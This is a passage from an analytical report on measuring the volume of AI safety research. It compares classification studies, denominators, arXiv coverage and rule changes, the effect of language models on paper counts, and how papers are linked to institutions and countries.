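The narrow counts grow much faster than the broad ones. Silva's share rises about thirteenfold in five years, while Stanford HAI describes the responsible AI share at general conferences as flat since 2019. Fairness, privacy and explainability were already established subjects by then, but work on aligning and securing highly capable models started from almost nothing. Estimates of safety research's growth therefore depend heavily on which of these subjects they include.

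Adding Silva's ethics papers to the safety papers raises the 2025 share to 12.4%, close to the figure in *Brainrot*. The AI Index's 641 security and safety papers were about 4% of the roughly 16,000 papers its six conferences accepted in 2025. Silva's figure would fall from 6.4% to about 4.3% without interpretability, which fits more naturally under transparency in the AI Index. The conferences differ, so these matches may be partly luck, but they suggest that different definitions explain much of the disagreement.

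Different keyword lists can also give very different shares for the same conference. Chalkidis and Søgaard's safety keywords matched about 15% of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, while Stanford HAI's responsible AI keywords matched 67% in 2025. Even 67% seems low for a conference devoted to these subjects.

The AI Index's country figures are harder to believe. They give the United States 788 papers and China 322 in 2024, then 394 and 812 in 2025. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But the figures imply that US output halved while the total grew by 19%, so a change in the data or method is at least as likely an explanation.

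### Separating safety from ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to separate AI safety research from AI ethics research in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They left out arXiv, partly to avoid counting papers twice, as preprints and as conference papers. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter the 11,831 matching papers down to 6,442 whose main contribution was in either field.

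The study classified each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. It found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. A paper's classification therefore depended on its wording. "Explainability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so two papers on the same method could be placed in different fields.

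The keywords performed poorly in testing, so a language model was needed. The safety list wrongly matched 41% of papers outside its category, and the ethics list wrongly matched 56%. Like ETO's validation set, this test exaggerates how often the method would go wrong across the whole field, since only 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword from either list.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) separates AI ethics papers from AI safety papers by source. Its 1,770 ethics papers come from two ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so its 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and the output of selected organizations and researchers. The totals are nearly equal, but they depend on the choice of sources and so don't measure the relative size of the two fields.

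### Definition and denominator

Silva isolated the effect of classification by comparing how the two studies labeled the 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, Silva's first screening put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The two studies agreed far more often on ethics, where Silva's screening gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as ethics.

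A broader definition doesn't always produce a larger count. Silva's screening found 3,172 possible safety papers, but only about 680 of them were matched with papers in Roytburg and Miller's data. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, and because about a fifth of their papers from the shared conferences could not be matched. Their keyword search probably also missed many safety papers, so the language model never read them.

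The safety share also depends on the denominator, the total number of papers counted. ETO's total is about 2 million articles, including a great deal of applied work in fields such as medicine, while Silva's is 69,290 papers from selective conferences. Over their full periods, the two give similar safety shares, about 2.8% and 3.1%, but only because two differences nearly cancel out. ETO counts far more kinds of work as safety, but such work makes up a smaller proportion of the research it covers.

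Roughly matching Silva's definition of safety to ETO's shows the effect of the denominator. ETO's definition includes most work on bias, which Silva treats as ethics. Adding Silva's 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination to the 2,182 safety papers raises the conference share to 5.7%, about twice ETO's figure. Adding robustness and explainability, which ETO also counts, would widen the gap. Safety, under a definition like ETO's, is therefore at least twice as common at these conferences as in AI research as a whole.

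The period covered also affects the comparison. ETO's share and Silva's 3.1% each combine six years of papers, while Silva's share for 2025 alone is 6.4%. Comparing the 2025 figure with ETO's six-year share would make the gap between conferences and the wider field look larger than it is.

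## What does an arXiv count miss or inflate?

An arXiv count leaves out research that authors publish only elsewhere, and it includes papers that never pass peer review. The size of these errors changes over time, which can distort the trend. Researchers now post more of their papers than they used to, arXiv has tightened its rules, and language models have made papers easier to write.

### Published research that is not on arXiv

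Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for papers from 63 selective computer science conferences, matching them by title and author. They found 23% of the 2017 papers there, compared with 1% ten years earlier. The share was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but only 18% at IJCAI, a general AI conference, and 15% at ICRA, a robotics conference. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found over 55% of the papers from NeurIPS 2017 on arXiv.

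The most recent figures come from Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. About 80% of the papers from three leading conferences in 2022–2024 had an arXiv identifier in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of research papers. The table adds the two 2017 figures for comparison:

| Conference | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | over 55% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 80.3% |
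| ICML | 65% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| ICLR | – | 80.4% | 83.1% | 84.2% |

When the share of NeurIPS papers on arXiv rises from 55% to 80%, arXiv gets 45% more NeurIPS papers even if the conference publishes the same number. The shares at these three conferences changed little between 2022 and 2024, so this source of growth had probably almost ended there.

Coverage is much lower in computer security. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) searched arXiv for 2,537 papers from four top security conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found 29.2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only arXiv's cryptography and security category.

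This gap could distort a count of safety research, since work on attacks against language models appears at both machine learning and security conferences. Suppose each type of conference published 1,000 such papers. At coverage rates of 80% and 29.2%, arXiv would hold 800 of the machine learning conference papers and 292 of the security conference papers, and machine learning conferences would seem to produce 73% of the work instead of half.

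### Preprints that never pass peer review

The best available estimate of how many preprints reach a journal or conference comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*. They traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008–2017 in three steps:

1. arXiv's own records gave publication details for 28.7%.
2. A search of two publication databases for the same title and first author found another 37.0%.
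3. A language model that compared titles found 11.4% more, published under a changed title.

In total, about 77% had been published. The last group is the least certain, because the model classified only 78% of test pairs correctly. An analyst who kept only the papers with publication details on arXiv would have discarded over 60% of the published ones.

The published share fell over the decade, perhaps partly because later papers had less time to get through review. Lin and colleagues collected their data in mid-2019, less than two years after the papers from late 2017 appeared. Their sample also predates the recent surge in AI papers, so the share could be quite different now.

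Unpublished papers had a median of one citation, compared with ten for published papers. But the paper that introduced ADADELTA, a method for training neural networks, had over 3,000 citations without appearing in a journal or conference. Dropping unpublished papers would remove a lot of rarely cited work along with a few influential papers.

Authors have also started posting earlier. In 2017, 46% of papers at the ACL conference were on arXiv, but only 9% had appeared there before peer review ended. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 computing academics for *Everyone Else Does It*, and several described a shift from posting after acceptance to posting at submission. One explained that ACL had dropped its ban on posting papers shortly before submission. A shift like this raises the count once. If every author in a field began posting three months earlier, that year's count would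 include fifteen months of papers, an increase of 25%.

### Safety research outside arXiv

Some safety research never becomes a paper. Companies post results on their own websites and keep some work private, and independent researchers often use forums such as the Alignment Forum.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated January 2022 to July 2024. They checked the companies' websites for links to research, then searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The first version left out some arXiv papers because of an error in their code, which they later corrected.

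The method used by Delaney and colleagues still misses unpublished work and results that companies shared outside papers. They give several reasons why a company might not publish, including commercial advantage, national security and the effort of writing a paper. These reasons apply more to some topics than to others. Research on how models work internally (interpretability) is fairly safe to publish, while research on defending models against attack (robustness) may help attackers. Interpretability made up 24% of the 80 papers and robustness 13%, but the companies may divide their actual effort differently.

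*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covered generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. When each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

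Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers they studied from OpenAlex, which includes most arXiv papers but not those published only on company websites. They found no Anthropic papers in it. Anthropic does post papers on arXiv, so OpenAlex probably had not linked them to the company. The researchers therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites, but did not do the same for Meta.

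Even then, their data apparently lacked OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have increased OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709 citations, by more than 70%.

Counting website posts directly also has problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. However, a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a list of papers, which the analysis describes as its biggest fault. Anthropic's share may also have fallen only because its product teams had begun to publish more.

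### Changes to arXiv's rules

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer accept review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. It said that language models had led to a flood of such papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated how many papers the rule could affect. They used a language model to pick out review, survey and position papers in samples from the ten largest computer science categories between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the ten are shown here:

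| arXiv category | Review, survey and position papers |
|---|---|
| Computers and society | 49.2% |
| Human-computer interaction | 23.3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 15.8% |
| Cryptography and security | 15.2% |
| Language | 9.4% |
| Machine learning | 5.7% |
| Computer vision | 2.4% |

AI governance is likely to be among the subjects most affected, because much work on policy and ethics appears under computers and society. Elazar and Antoniak also found that safety topics have a much higher rate of review papers than most topics. The percentages are upper limits on the losses, since authors can still post these papers once they pass peer review, but the papers will reach arXiv later than before. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) similarly argues that the rule brings peer review's selection into a repository that was meant to work without it.

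The rule can lower safety's share of papers even if research doesn't change. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 50 are about safety, and 20% of the safety papers and 6% of the others are unreviewed surveys or position papers. Removing these leaves 40 safety papers and 893 others, so safety's share falls from 5.0% to 4.3%.

A second rule took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Contaldi (2026), arXiv now allows each submitter only two new papers per calendar month, because of an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The limit applies to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns submitting, and it probably affects solo authors more than large research groups. Monthly counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

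### Do language models inflate the count?

Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists' output before and after the scientists started using language models to write, and found that it rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the scientist's field and background.

Critics have challenged the method, as Contaldi explains. The study dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which one of their abstracts passed a detection threshold. An abstract is more likely to pass in a month when the scientist posts several papers, because there are more abstracts to test. If each abstract had a 10% chance of passing by accident, a scientist would have a 10% chance of being counted as an adopter in a month with one paper and a 34% chance in a month with four. Adoption dates would then tend to fall in productive months whether or not language models had any effect. The critics found that the method also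 produced an increase when they assigned adoption dates artificially.

Contaldi avoided detection altogether and looked only at the number of submissions. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction. For each group of categories, the analysis fitted a growth trend to January 2022–November 2025 and compared it with the following ten months:

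| Papers | Annual growth, 2022 to November 2025 | December 2025 to September 2026, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| All without a computer science label | 8% | +17% |
| Mathematics without a computer science label | 7% | +27% |
| All computer science | 24% | +6% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 18% | +6% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 47% | −5% |
| Language (cs.CL) | 44% | −21% |

Outside computer science, growth in arXiv submissions stayed near its long-term rate for three years after ChatGPT's release, then jumped around the time companies released models able to work on their own for long periods. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In mathematics, about two-thirds of the increase came from more authors rather than from a few people submitting many papers each.

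The steady growth before 2026 is hard to reconcile with the upper end of Kusumegi and colleagues' range. If a fifth of scientists in a field had raised their output by 89%, the field's total would have grown by an extra 18%.

The AI and language categories show no such jump. Language papers still increased by 19% in the first nine months of 2026, but this was below their trend of 44% a year. Language models may still have affected AI paper counts. AI researchers were already using them between 2022 and 2025, so any effect from those years is part of the trend and can't be separated from the boom in AI research.

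There is direct evidence that language models write a growing share of the text. Elazar and Antoniak applied two detection methods to computer science papers other than reviews and position papers. The estimated share of machine-written papers rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025 by one method, and from 2.7% to 23.3% by the other. Neither method shows whether a paper would have existed without a language model, which is what matters for a count. A researcher may use one to polish a paper they would have written anyway.

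The surge in other fields also lowers AI's share of arXiv. Papers with a computer science label made up half of submissions in September 2026. If both computer science and the other fields had stayed on trend, the share would have been about 53%, based on how far each exceeded its trend on average over the ten months. An analyst who saw only the percentage could mistake a surge in mathematics papers for a slowdown in AI.

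### Linking papers to institutions and countries

arXiv's records list authors' names but seldom their institutions, so analysts who want country figures must get them from another database. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, describe how Nesta did this for arXlive, its tool for monitoring arXiv. Nesta's account of its earlier work gives the steps:

1. Search for each paper's title in Microsoft Academic Graph and take the authors' institutions from the matching record.
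2. Match each institution's name to GRID, a public database of research institutions, allowing for differences in spelling.
3. Take the location from the GRID entry.

The title search succeeded for 90% of the papers, which were mostly in computer science, but finding an institution was harder. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) used the same approach on all 1.84 million arXiv papers up to August 2020 and obtained institutions for just over one million. The rest included many early papers and some from less well-known institutions in developing countries. Country shares based on the matched papers would therefore tend to be too high for countries with famous universities and companies.

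A single Google paper could also match several countries, because Microsoft Academic Graph treated Google as one institution while GRID had a separate entry for each country where Google operates. Klinger and colleagues counted Google once per paper and ignored the location, which works for comparing companies but not countries. They also found that DeepMind's papers were filed under Google and that OpenAI was missing from GRID. To correct both problems, they collected the arXiv identifiers of the papers listed on the two companies' websites.

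In 2026, COMET released affiliation data for all of arXiv, which should reduce the need for the title search. Analysts will still have to decide which country gets credit for a paper from a multinational company.

### What arXiv data are good for

arXiv's main advantage is speed. The security papers that Barbieri and colleagues found on arXiv had appeared there a median of five months before their conferences. The data are also open, and each paper has a permanent identifier, which is how Klinger and colleagues could correct the DeepMind and OpenAI records. They argue that arXiv may also capture more company research than journals do, because companies want to announce results quickly and have less to gain from formal publication.

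Many papers also come with their source files, which make the full text easy for software to read. Ritzert used these files to extract 27,723 benchmark results from the tables of 885 papers. Safety researchers could also use source files to find work whose abstract never mentions safety, which a classifier limited to titles and abstracts would miss.

arXiv is therefore well suited to spotting new topics early and to studying what machine learning papers contain. It can also show how a topic's share of machine learning papers has changed since 2022, when posting rates at the main conferences had leveled off. For that purpose, analysts should remove review and position papers from the whole period, so that the 2025 rule doesn't create a false drop. They could then repeat the count using only papers accepted at a fixed set of conferences. If safety's share rises by a similar amount there, changes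 in who posts to arXiv are unlikely to be the cause.

An arXiv count alone is a poor basis for ranking countries or comparing fields with different posting habits. It also can't show how much safety research a company does, because nobody outside the company knows how much it leaves unpublished.
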